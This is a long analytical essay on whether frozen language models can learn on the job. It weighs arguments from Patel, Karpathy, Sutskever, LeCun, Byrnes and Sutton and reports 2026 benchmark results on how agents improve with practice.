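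In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still argues that missing learning abilities make models less productive. He says that a system able to solve a famous open problem in mathematics still can't be his video editor. But he has changed his mind about automated AI research, the route he dismissed in December 2025. He now expects it to produce as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

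Patel was persuaded by AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve problems from a school competition. In 2026, by OpenAI's account, one solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carried a million-dollar prize. Models made this progress without showing much ability to ask deep questions. Patel thinks AI research suits them even better, because a company mostly wants to know which recipe trains a better model, and it can measure that without a new theory. Persistence and wide knowledge might then be enough to find the missing learning method. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* similarly argues that automated researchers would replace today's algorithms with one that needs far less data.

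Patel also relies on a study by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems that spent three months inside Anthropic. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), whose author works at OpenAI, METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Critics complained that Anthropic had redacted much of the data and noted that its spending on computing power was growing even faster. If research on continual learning also went twice as fast, ten years of work would take five. But METR's finding covers well-specified tasks, and much of the case for a decade is that nobody knows how to specify the problem of continual learning.

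One critic, Cindy Wu, told Patel that defining the right measure is most of the work of building AGI. Patel replied that good measures already exist, including how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. That measure tests learning directly, but learning over six months in a job is harder to measure because each full trial takes six months, unless researchers find a reliable shortcut.

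Success in mathematics may also be a poor guide to other work. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* describes a plausible period of several years, in the late 2020s and early 2030s, when AI is far better than people at mathematics but still worse at most white-collar jobs. Some researchers also still expect automation to take longer. Patel (2026), introducing *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce AI that surpasses every human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

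### Karpathy and Sutskever

Andrej Karpathy gave his ten-year estimate in an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he said "the problems are tractable, but they're still difficult". The industry was talking about a "year of agents", but he thought a decade of agents was more likely. He said agents could not yet do the work of an employee or an intern because they lacked continual learning, were poor at using computers and had several other weaknesses that would take time to fix. He compared a person's working day to a context window, and suggested that sleep moves some of its contents into longer-term storage in a way that language models can't yet match. Another reason for patience was his "march of nines", the idea that each further step in reliability takes about as much work as the last.

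Karpathy based his figure of ten years on experience. He had worked in AI for about fifteen years and had seen many predictions fail, and a decade felt right to him for problems this difficult. His estimate is an informed judgement, but it leaves unclear which step would take so long.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, was more specific in November 2025. He told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they are much worse at applying what they have learned to new situations. He was trying to explain why models did so well on tests yet made elementary mistakes in use, such as bringing back one software bug while fixing another. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for ten thousand hours and masters every known technique. A second student practises for a hundred hours, does nearly as well,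 and will probably have the better career. Sutskever thought a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

His comparison challenges the optimists' hopes for RL environments, because more environments might just give the first student more practice. The mathematical results of 2026, which came after both interviews, count against a strong version of this claim, since a model can't solve an open problem by recalling its solution. They are weaker evidence about the second student's advantage in fields without checkable answers. Sutskever has a commercial interest in this view, because his company is betting on new research rather than on scale alone.

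### Where the three camps part

The middle group and the optimists disagree about whether the gains from workarounds build on each other. After keeping notes for a year, the accountant's assistant will probably avoid the mistakes recorded in them. The harder test is whether it also learns a new client's habits faster than it could have in its first week, as the junior colleague would. If it does, better notes and longer context windows may amount to something like professional growth. Patel doubts it, because people turn experience into general intuitions, while a context window mostly preserves the details. He therefore wants the lessons stored in the model's weights.

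Patel disagrees with the sceptics and thinks this can happen within the present approach. He argues that pretraining gave models enough knowledge to benefit from RL, and that RL is making them competent enough to gain useful experience at work. Distillation could then add that experience to the same weights, and he doesn't think the network's basic design is the main obstacle. Rich Sutton wants a different starting point. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes his new company, Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continually from their own experience rather than from people. Karpathy, who used the word "tractable", is closer to Patel. Sutskever is harder to place, because he called poor generalisation "a very fundamental thing", and fixing it might change most of today's training method.

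## The case that frozen language models cannot close the gaps

There are four arguments that frozen language models cannot, even in principle, close the gaps. Yann LeCun argues that small errors multiply as an answer gets longer. Steven Byrnes argues that fixed weights can't support years of learning, and Richard Sutton argues that a system without goals and consequences has nothing to learn from. The fourth argument is based on mathematical proofs that hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as fact, is unavoidable. Any of these arguments, if sound, would mean that no amount of money or engineering talent could close the gaps with frozen models, but a single practical workaround is enough to defeat an argument of this kind.

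### Errors that multiply

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. His best-known objection concerns the way a language model writes, with each token depending on the ones before it. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reproduces the argument from his slides of September 2025, where he called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Spelled out, it runs:

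1. At each step there is some probability, e, that the model leaves the set of correct answers.
2. Errors at different steps are independent, and e stays the same as the answer grows.
3. A model that has left the set of correct answers never gets back.
4. An answer of n steps is therefore correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which approaches zero as n grows.

With an average of one error per thousand steps (e = 0.001), a thousand-step answer is right 37% of the time, and a ten-thousand-step answer is almost never right. Better training can lower e, but this only postpones the decline. If e were ten times smaller, accuracy would fall to 37% at ten thousand steps instead of one thousand.

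In some tasks, a small increase in size adds many steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) applies LeCun's formula to such puzzles with an error rate of 5% per step. At that rate, a model would solve the five-disc version, which takes 31 moves, about one time in five, and would effectively never solve the ten-disc version, which takes 1,023 moves.

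*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, an essay that disputes the argument, quotes a supporter's explanation of why a model would be unable to recover from its mistakes. A language model learned to continue text that people wrote, but each token it adds takes the text slightly further from anything a person would have written, so its predictions get worse. Suppose it is commenting on a chess game and writes that a player has lost her queen when the queen is still on the board. Chess books hardly ever contain that mistake, so the model was trained on few examples of anyone correcting it. It continues as if the queen were gone and makes more mistakes.

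LeCun said in a 2024 interview that the argument's assumption of independent errors was a strong one, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). But he singled out the wrong assumption, because independence matters less than it seems. If an answer has to be flawless, the first error ruins it, whether or not it causes more. For the same reason, *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* seems wrong to claim that success rates must be lower than the formula predicts when one error makes the next step harder.

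The argument depends on the assumption that errors are never repaired. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a more formal treatment, defines success so that later tokens can never undo an earlier mistake. If the model, or something around it, caught and repaired 99% of errors, the rate of lasting errors would fall from one in a thousand steps to one in a hundred thousand, and the thousand-step answer would be right 99% of the time instead of 37%.

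If the system has only one chance to fix each mistake, its success rate still falls as tasks get longer, and the same system would be back at 37% after a hundred thousand steps. But it may later notice a mistake it missed at first. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests modelling the system as either on track or off track, with some chance of recovering at every step. If it goes off track once in a thousand steps and has a 10% chance per step of recovering, it will be on track about 99% of the time, however long the task. Miranda offers this as a hypothesis to test against real systems and reports no results yet.

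A model can repair errors by rereading its work. RL encourages this because the model trains on its own attempts, mistakes included, and noticing a mistake can earn a reward. The supporter's chess explanation fits these models much less well than it fitted models trained only on human text. Software can also check each step, as Lean does for mathematical proofs. Or the model can make several attempts and take the most common answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which this raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points without retraining. Voting works when the attempts go wrong in different ways, but if the model lacks a fact, every attempt may contain the same error.

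Arbuzov and colleagues also dispute that every step carries the same risk. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context, and argue that the serious errors fall on these key tokens. If a text needs only a limited number of key tokens, making it longer eventually adds no risk. But that limit is a hypothesis, and the evidence they cite doesn't establish it. If key tokens stayed at 9% of the text, the chance of success would still fall exponentially with length, only more slowly.

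LeCun's formula fails as an impossibility proof because it would also imply that people cannot complete long tasks. An accountant who made one irreparable mistake per thousand steps would ruin every set of annual accounts, but she can correct mistakes because she reconciles the totals and hears from the bank when something is wrong. The formula is still a good warning about work in which nothing reveals a mistake. A misfiled client dinner produces no error message, and the assistant may classify it the same way every time it checks. How often models fail on long tasks has to be measured, and the section "Whether reliability is rising fast enough" covers that question.

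### The world models LeCun is building

LeCun no longer relies on the formula, but he still holds the conclusion he drew from it. On 16 September 2026 he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that language models are "not a viable path" to systems with human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's French-language report, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*. His recent arguments are mostly about the physical world. At Davos in January, according to Fortune (2026), he said language models had succeeded "because language is easy", and pointed to the lack of household robots and fully self-driving cars. He accepts that language models do well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are comparatively predictable, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) after a speech in Seoul in October.

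His alternative is a world model, a system that predicts what will happen if it takes a certain action. It can then plan by trying different sequences of actions in the model and choosing the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. For a trip from New York to Paris, it would first choose the means of transport and only later work out how to cross the street.

LeCun uses a design called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, to learn such a model from video. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token, but no one can list every possible next frame of a video. Predicting each pixel would waste effort on unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. JEPA turns the visible part of a video into a compact summary and predicts the summary of the hidden part, so it can leave out such details.

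Some evidence suggests that this teaches a system about physics. PPC Land reports that the video version, V-JEPA, makes much larger prediction errors when an object in a video does something physically impossible. Another world model, DINO-WM, predicts how different actions will change a scene and uses those predictions to plan how a robot should handle objects. LeCun now pursues these ideas at his own company, AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion, according to Brown University (2026). The funding shows investors' interest, but AMI Labs still has to build a system that outperforms language models at the work in dispute.

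World models also suffer from compounding error. To plan twenty steps ahead, the system has to predict each state from the previous predicted state, so an early mistake can spoil every later prediction. The usual remedy is to take one step, look at the result and plan again, which is the same kind of fix that works for language models. JEPA also doesn't by itself enable a system to learn after release. A developer could freeze a world model just as it freezes a language model, and the accountant would then have to repeat her correction on Tuesday even if the system understood physics better. LeCun's proposal is more relevant to robots and driving than to memory or learning on the job.

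### Fixed weights and open-ended skill

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, goes straight to continual learning. His starting point in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) is that debates about language models reduce the problem to memory, when a learner also has to build new ways of understanding the world. The argument against frozen models then has this form:

1. A frozen model's output is a fixed function of the text in its context window, and the window has a limit.
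2. A beginner becomes an expert through a very long series of changes, in which new concepts build on earlier new concepts.
3. A fixed function can imitate a few of these changes, but not millions of them.
4. A frozen model therefore can't accumulate open-ended skill.

His central examples of real learners are the human brain and game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, which started with random weights and reached expert level by playing against itself. He argues that no set of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old grows into a world expert of 35. He also imagines sealing a large group of human geniuses in a datacentre for a hundred years, with a virtual world to live in, and expects that they would produce whole new fields of science and schools of philosophy. He doesn't think frozen language models could do the same, because he thinks a model couldn't even understand,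 criticise and extend a wholly unfamiliar science from a giant textbook in its context window.

The step from a few changes to millions needs the most support, and Byrnes defends it with an example about imitation. A program called a deep Q network learns the Atari game Breakout by changing its weights based on the results of its moves. Suppose a transformer is trained on the program's million rounds of improvement to predict each next move, and its developer then freezes its weights and lets it play. Byrnes says the transformer would not keep improving over the next ten million moves and end up far better than any play in its training data. An ideal imitator that could consider every possible algorithm would find the deep Q network's learning rule and run it. But training a real transformer only finds the weights that best fit the examples, and the transformer must then reproduce with those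 fixed weights what the deep Q network did by changing its own.

One of Byrnes's readers supports his argument with a point about the transformer's design. Learning is sequential, since a learner tests its current idea, adjusts it and tests again. In a single pass, a transformer can perform only about as many such adjustments in a row as it has layers, however much text it reads. The limit is less strict for a model that writes out its reasoning, because each new token starts another pass. Byrnes doesn't think even 10,000 passes would change his conclusion.

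The best reply is that a model with external memory isn't a bounded system. In 1936 Alan Turing described an abstract machine with a fixed table of rules and an unlimited tape that it can read and write. Such a machine can carry out any computation, including any learning algorithm, although its rules never change. A frozen model that can read and write files has the same general structure. Its context window limits how much it can process at once, but not how much the whole system can store or compute over time. An agent could even write a training program and run it on the records of its work to produce a network with new weights.

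Byrnes's answer to a similar proposal is that the learning would then come from the training code rather than from imitation. This preserves the claim in his title but gives up the broader conclusion that a system built around a frozen model can't learn. When another reader suggests a network with an enormous internal state, Byrnes also concedes that it could, in principle, imitate another learner's weight changes. But he thinks that no one could train it to do so, and that running it would take many orders of magnitude more computation than running the original learner. The dispute is therefore about practicality. Possibility in Turing's sense doesn't settle it, because a person with a rulebook and enough paper and time could also simulate AlphaZero.

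Byrnes and his readers exchanged only thin evidence on the practical question. One reader cited an experiment in which a transformer imitated a learning agent and then appeared to learn faster than the agent had. Byrnes pointed out that the transformer might only have copied strategies the agent found later in its training. Someone who watches a friend take an hour to beat a video game opponent, then wins in five minutes with the same strategy, has learned how to beat that opponent but not how to learn. He proposed a better test, in which the training examples stop while the teacher is still mediocre, to see whether the imitator keeps improving beyond the teacher's level. The reader conceded that the experiment's graph did not show this.

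Another reader trained a small network to imitate a method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The training runs lasted 50 steps, and the network kept learning successfully up to step 100. Imitated learning did continue beyond the examples here, but in a tiny case that is very far from developing a new science.

Coding agents look like stronger evidence against Byrnes. One reader observed that the same reasoning might have led someone ten years ago to say that a transformer could never handle eight hours of work on an unfamiliar program. Byrnes thinks such work involves no learning for a model already trained on so much code. One well-known training collection contains two billion lines, which would take a person a hundred years to read, day and night. Someone who had read that much could probably do the work by recombining familiar pieces. This is plausible, but it makes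 his claim hard to test, since almost any success could count as recombination. The textbook test and the mediocre teacher are more useful because it is clear in advance what would count against him.

A serious doubt remains about how much a model with frozen weights can get out of its notes. One reader of the essay noticed that Claude understood book-length documents much better when it read them in full than when it could only consult them. An agent with a thousand volumes of its own excellent notes could have the same difficulty. Byrnes expects someone to invent real continual learning eventually, as an ordinary learning algorithm that changes a model's weights. He says the essay isn't meant to show that language models can't reach superintelligence. He also doubts that language models working alone could put new concepts into their own weights, but he gives no detailed argument for this.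 Without that further claim, frozen weights make continual learning a research problem rather than a fundamental one.

### Goals and feedback from the world

In a September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that to learn from experience, a system has to act, observe the result, and change so that it does better next time. This requires a goal, which defines "better", and feedback from the world. He argued that a pretrained language model has neither. It learns to predict what a person would write next, not what would happen. It may complete a recipe perfectly, but its training doesn't test whether the cake rises. When the model is in use, a surprising reply from a user doesn't change it lastingly. Sutton concludes that such a model doesn't learn from experience and is the wrong starting point for a system that should.

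Sutton's description fits pretraining well, but developers now also use reinforcement learning on theorems or programs, which gives the model a goal, and a checker supplies the consequence. When Patel raised the case of mathematics in the interview, Sutton accepted that a system looking for a proof has a goal in some sense, but he considered mathematics closer to planning because its consequences can be calculated. In the physical world, a system has to try actions to discover their consequences.

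The distinction is fair, but it doesn't support his conclusion. A program that controls a browser or runs a laboratory instrument gets results that no one could calculate in advance, and developers can use those results in reinforcement learning. Starting from imitation may even help, because a system with random weights would almost never write a working program and so would almost never receive a reward to learn from.

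Sutton's argument is stronger about what happens after release. The accountant's correction on Monday is the kind of feedback he means, and the frozen model never learns from it. Even during training, people choose the goals and build most of the checkers. Byrnes contrasts systems that learn mathematics using the proof checker Lean with human mathematicians, who made progress for thousands of years without such software and had to develop their own sense of when an argument worked.

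ChatGPT could be said to learn from consequences, in a loose sense, across the successive models that make it up. A reader of Byrnes's essay imagines a scientist who studies it for several years without knowing that the models change. The scientist would conclude that it had learned, because behaviour that annoyed users became rarer. But this learning depended at every stage on developers, who decided which complaints mattered and what to change, and it happened separately for each new release. To meet Sutton's critique, developers would still need to connect the results of real work to the training of the model that did it. Sutton and David Silver proposed such a programme under the name "Era of Experience", which the section "Whether deployment can become the main source of training" discusses.

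### The proofs that hallucination is unavoidable

The most rigorous of the four arguments has the least practical force. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a computer program that answers questions, and the truth as a function that gives the correct answer to each one. A model hallucinates if even one of its answers differs from the function's. The paper's central method goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Georg Cantor. It starts with a list of models that a program can generate and a list of all possible questions, then constructs an answer key. The key's answer to the first question differs from the first model's, its answer to the second question differs from the second model's, and so on, so every model gets at least one answer wrong. A more careful construction makes every model wrong infinitely often. A program can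 also generate the key, so the truth that the models get wrong is itself computable.

The conclusion follows from the definitions, but it applies to every computer program, including any that LeCun or Sutton might build, so it gives no reason to replace language models with something else. The ceiling on reliability in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* gives no such reason either, because it holds for any model. The hallucination proof also doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about questions people ask. An assistant that made one mistake in a trillion answers would satisfy the theorem. The definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever a correct answer exists, although most people would call it honest.

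Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute hallucinations to how developers train and grade models. They show that producing only true statements is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is true. A model can't make that judgement about facts without a pattern, such as a stranger's birthday, if it has seen too little evidence. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

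Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests reward guessing. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model that is 30% sure gains 0.3 points on average by guessing, so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the instructions. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the average score only when the model is more than 75% sure. A guess at 60% confidence would lose 0.6 points on average.

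They also give a simple counterexample to the idea that hallucination is inevitable. A program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator, and otherwise say it doesn't know. It would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use as an assistant.

Figures OpenAI published alongside the paper show the benefit and limits of abstaining. On the SimpleQA test, OpenAI's older model o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got almost as many right, at 22%, but answered only 26% wrongly and declined 52%. This large drop in errors came from a change in behaviour rather than a new kind of machine. However, the newer model was still wrong on more than half of the questions it did answer.

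Abstaining can thus prevent false statements without making a system reliable. It also shifts the difficulty to identifying which of the model's answers are likely to be wrong. An assistant that flagged the one client dinner in twenty it was about to misfile would save the accountant from checking the other nineteen. If it flagged the wrong dinners, she would still have to check them all.

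## Whether current systems improve with practice

Much of the argument between Patel and the optimists is about whether a frozen model with notes and a long context window gets better at a job by doing it. In 2026 several groups tried to measure this. This is hard because an assistant that handles its fortieth expense report well may have learned from the previous thirty-nine, may have been good at expense reports from the start, or may have been given an easy one.

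Rising scores from one model to the next don't settle the question either. According to Epoch AI's page listing researcher Benjamin Ou's reports, models could barely beat the card game Slay the Spire a few months before October 2026, but by then newer ones were winning over 90% of games at its easiest setting. Because the gains came from new models, they don't show that any one model gets better by playing.

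Testers can isolate the effect of practice by running the same system twice on the same jobs, once with its memory of earlier jobs intact and once with that memory wiped before each job. The system's initial ability and the difficulty of the jobs are the same in both runs, so apart from luck, any difference in scores comes from practice.

### Practice on six jobs

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, express this difference as a share of the room for improvement:

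normalized gain = (stateful score − stateless score) / (maximum score − stateless score)

The stateful score is the system's average with its history, and the stateless score is its average without it. Suppose the accountant's assistant scores 40 out of 100 on a batch of reports when it starts each one fresh, and 55 when it keeps its history. It gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. A stronger assistant that scores 80 fresh and 82 with its history does better work but learns less from the job, because it gained only 2 of a possible 20 points, or 10%.

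The method works only if the task contains something the model couldn't already know. Asawa and colleagues therefore built six tasks around hidden patterns, and two or three specialists checked that each was realistic and that experience should help. The agent fixes bugs in two software projects, maps which radio channels are in use, predicts survival from a fictional disease, answers questions about a database, plays poker against opponents with fixed habits, and forecasts sales for a furniture retailer.

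In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and reviews and may run up to 15 exploratory queries for each. Correct answers earn more when they take fewer queries, and wrong answers earn nothing. The column names are cryptic abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. An agent that remembers these details can sometimes answer with one query where an agent without that memory needs two or three. After question 20, the researchers change the database. For example, they add a column with updated prices for electronics but leave the old column in place, so an agent that relies on its memory will keep reading the old prices.

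In June 2026 the simplest system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window, had the highest gain, at 25.4%. Claude Code, which summarises the history when it gets long, reached 23.9% with the same model. When Sonnet had to keep a notepad instead, its gain fell to 18.2%.

Most of the dedicated memory systems also did worse than plain context. ACE, which updates a playbook of lessons after each problem, gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4, compared with 20.1% for plain context with the same model. ACE also cost more than three times as much to run. Mem0, which extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step, gained 20.2%, about the same as plain context, but its overall performance was lower. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often held on to early mistakes after feedback contradicted them, and that memory systems stored false generalisations and outdated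 beliefs.

Improvement varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The leading system clearly learned to forecast sales and map radio channels, but improved little at fixing bugs or playing poker. It learned least on the fictional disease task, where the data come from five studies with different biases and the agent never sees its score. Specialists had judged the underlying pattern learnable, but no system found it.

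Even a perfect learner would gain less than 100%, so a gain of 25.4% doesn't mean that the system missed three quarters of what it could have learned. In the database task, the maximum score requires answering every question correctly without any exploratory queries, even at the start, when nobody could know what the columns mean. In poker, the maximum comes from a simulated expert who knows each opponent's strategy from the first hand. There is no human score yet to show how far below 100% a perfect learner would fall.

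Snorkel AI is still collecting human results for some of the tasks. The company supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, and it helped write and fund the benchmark alongside university researchers. It therefore has some commercial interest in tests that current models fail, though readers can inspect the formula and task descriptions.

The leaderboard has changed since the paper came out. In late November 2026, the top gain on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* was 24.1%, shared by Claude Code and plain context, both with Sonnet 4.6. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 had overtaken plain context, 22.4% to 18.9%, so the claim that dedicated memory doesn't help is weaker than it was in June. The leaderboard has no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7, from April, and no system that changes its weights.

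### One board game, July to October 2026

For EBR-bench, Epoch AI had agents repeatedly play one unfamiliar game, Earthborne Rangers, a mostly card-based board game in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. The test covers the first five days of the story, which contain 21 objectives and take an experienced person two to four hours. Agents get the rules, a card database and a place to keep notes. When the context window fills up, the harness summarizes the history, so specific lessons from one game can reach later ones only through the summary and the notes.

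In the first results, published in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below an expert's 20 objectives. Newer models scored somewhat higher than older ones, but they did so from the first game.

The agents' main tactical weakness was handling fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue and plays about 15 rounds a day, while random play loses 3.5 cards per round. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1, which left them about half as many rounds as the expert. The agents also experimented too little. They could choose among 32 broad types of deck, and the best deck might earn twice as much as the worst, but they mostly reused the same few types. Opus 4.8 tried only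 about a quarter as many types as some older models.

Epoch AI then gave the agents a strategy guide with everything an experienced player could think of. With it, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so part of the problem was applying lessons rather than discovering them. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

At the end of July, Generality Labs, an auditor hired by Epoch AI, praised the game as a test but questioned whether the setup gave the agents a fair chance to learn. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the auditor found that agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. It recommended making the agents reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before each compaction, and giving them many more games.

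Epoch AI declined most of this because it considers managing notes and coping with compaction part of the skill. That makes sense for predicting how today's products behave, but it makes the test less informative about what the models could do with better software. The software clearly affects scores. When the harness compacted its history earlier, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or almost three objectives. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the same change.

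In response to the audit, Epoch AI pointed to a learning score it had just introduced. An agent plays ten games, and its result is the better of its last two scores. In a separate run, it plays only two games and must score as highly as it can straight away. The learning score is the difference between the two results. At the time of the audit, these learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero.

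Epoch AI also recruited 15 people, 13 of whom completed the experiment, and paid them for up to 60 hours of play with nearly the same information and interface. The best player reached all 21 objectives. Since a person's memory can't be erased, Epoch AI compared their last two games with their first two. This comparison may exaggerate how much people learned, because they knew the early games wouldn't count. Judging by the transcripts, though, they seem to have tried hard from the beginning.

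The results then changed abruptly with GPT-6 Astra, which, according to Epoch AI, got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card let it avoid much of the usual trouble with fatigue and travel. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI banned the card on 22 September because it wanted to test learning across the whole game rather than the discovery of one trick.

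Banning the overpowered card removes some evidence of learning, since a good learner should notice how strong it is. But a perfect score can't show whether Astra found the trick through practice or recognised it while reading the cards. Earlier models had played the card without realising how much it could do. The ban made no significant difference to scores in tests on several of them, so their results probably remain comparable.

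By October, Epoch AI was reporting clear gains from practice. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more of the 21 objectives when given ten games than when given two, and other leading models completed 2 to 3 more. As in July, the agents had frozen weights and kept notes. The gap shrank quickly without a new kind of learning mechanism, which fits the view that it is a near-term engineering problem.

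The five-objective gain calls for some caution because it comes from one setting among several, and Epoch AI had recently cut its larger experiments from ten runs to five. Epoch AI had also tried giving earlier models 18 games instead of 10, but it found consistently little benefit and dropped the longer runs in September. Whether Opus 5.5 would keep improving after ten games is an open question. People can need dozens of games to master Earthborne Rangers, so an agent that stopped improving after ten would still be a limited learner.

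### Twelve hours on one problem

A much larger experiment, *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026), found steady improvement. It gave agents 134 long tasks, including software projects, scientific data analysis, mathematical proofs and professional documents. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task. The agents had at least 12 hours, during which they could test their work, submit it to a hidden judge, and revise it in response to the feedback. Each of the five models attempted every task three times.

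On average, the best score so far followed what they call a log-sigmoid curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S(t) is the score after t hours, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time to reach half the ceiling, and β sets how steeply the score rises. With a ceiling of 60, a t_mid of one hour and a β of 1, an agent would score 30 after one hour, 40 after two, 48 after four and 53 after eight. Real agents had similarly diminishing returns. Opus 4.8 went from 39.0 at two hours to 45.7 at four, but only from 50.9 at ten hours to 51.3 at twelve.

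The proposed explanation treats a task as a network of partial successes, where each success makes neighbouring ones easier to reach. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow again near the end because little remains to be achieved. Progress depends on the logarithm of time because each step up in difficulty multiplies the number of possibilities the agent has to search.

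The curve fits the averages almost perfectly (R² = 0.998), but this is less impressive than it sounds because a best-so-far score can never fall, and averaging 134 tasks smooths out the plateaus and sudden jumps in each one. A similar S-shaped formula fits nearly as well, with a typical error of 0.398 points compared with 0.390, so the data can't show that the proposed mechanism is right. The curve's forecasts are better evidence for it. Fitted to only the first 6.5 hours, it predicted scores for the rest of the run with a typical error of less than one point.

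An agent with more time also has more chances to get lucky. To separate luck from experience, the ByteDance team gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, both as one continuous run and as six separate two-hour attempts that each started from nothing. The continuous runs averaged 43.0, while the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1. Keeping its history therefore raised the agent's score by about seven points. Some of that gain may have come from what the agent learned, and some from not having to rebuild the same draft five times, because a restarted agent loses its files along with its memory.

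*EdgeBench* claims that models' learning speed, measured as the average number of points gained in two hours, doubles about every three months. The claim is based on 18 tasks on which different models began with similar scores, around 7 out of 100. On these tasks, learning speed rose about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Newer models didn't always submit more attempts, but a larger share of their attempts improved the score.

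However, models with similar starting scores can still differ in ability. A better programmer will often write a better fix from the same error message without being a faster learner in any other sense. The trend also can't continue for long on this 100-point scale, since a model that starts at 7 can gain at most 93 points.

A system that improves one solution for twelve hours hasn't necessarily learned to do the job better. In one run, GPT-5.5 tried to reproduce the published analysis of the first detected gravitational waves. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over 224 submissions, only 27 of which raised it by at least a tenth of a percentage point. It worked systematically, finding the weakest part of the analysis and concentrating on that. But nobody then checked whether it could reach a similar score in fewer attempts on a second gravitational-wave signal, which would have been a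 better test of what it had learned.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the organisation ARC Prize, comes closer to that test in one respect, because an agent has to carry what it learns from one level of a game to the next. The games are turn-based puzzles without instructions, so the agent must also work out the rules and the goal. The benchmark resembles the video-game measure that Patel suggested to Cindy Wu.

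ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider's harness. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider's harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for Astra, also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

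Those two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% without its earlier reasoning and 98.6% with it. With extra reasoning switched off, the scores were 35.2% and 96.7%. Keeping the earlier reasoning helped far more than raising the reasoning setting, and made the runs over three times as fast.

Astra's weights were the same throughout, so most of its shortfall on the standard harness came from the software's limits on what it could retain. The model was mostly bad at writing down everything it would need later, but someone who saw only the standard harness results could have concluded that it was bad at learning new rules. Its notes were already unusually good, and used a compact algebraic shorthand it had invented for the positions of objects, the rules and its plans.

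Astra scored nearly perfectly and used fewer actions than the typical person on most levels (discussed further in the section "Whether scale closes the gap in sample efficiency"). ARC Prize is cautious about concluding that Astra now learns as people do, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. The games are also short. Participants in ARC Prize's human tests attempted about nine in 90 minutes.

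ARC Prize says that humans can solve all of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but this is true of people collectively, not of every player. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all 10 players solved one of the public games, 6 of 12 solved another, and only 2 of 14 solved a third.

### How well stored lessons work

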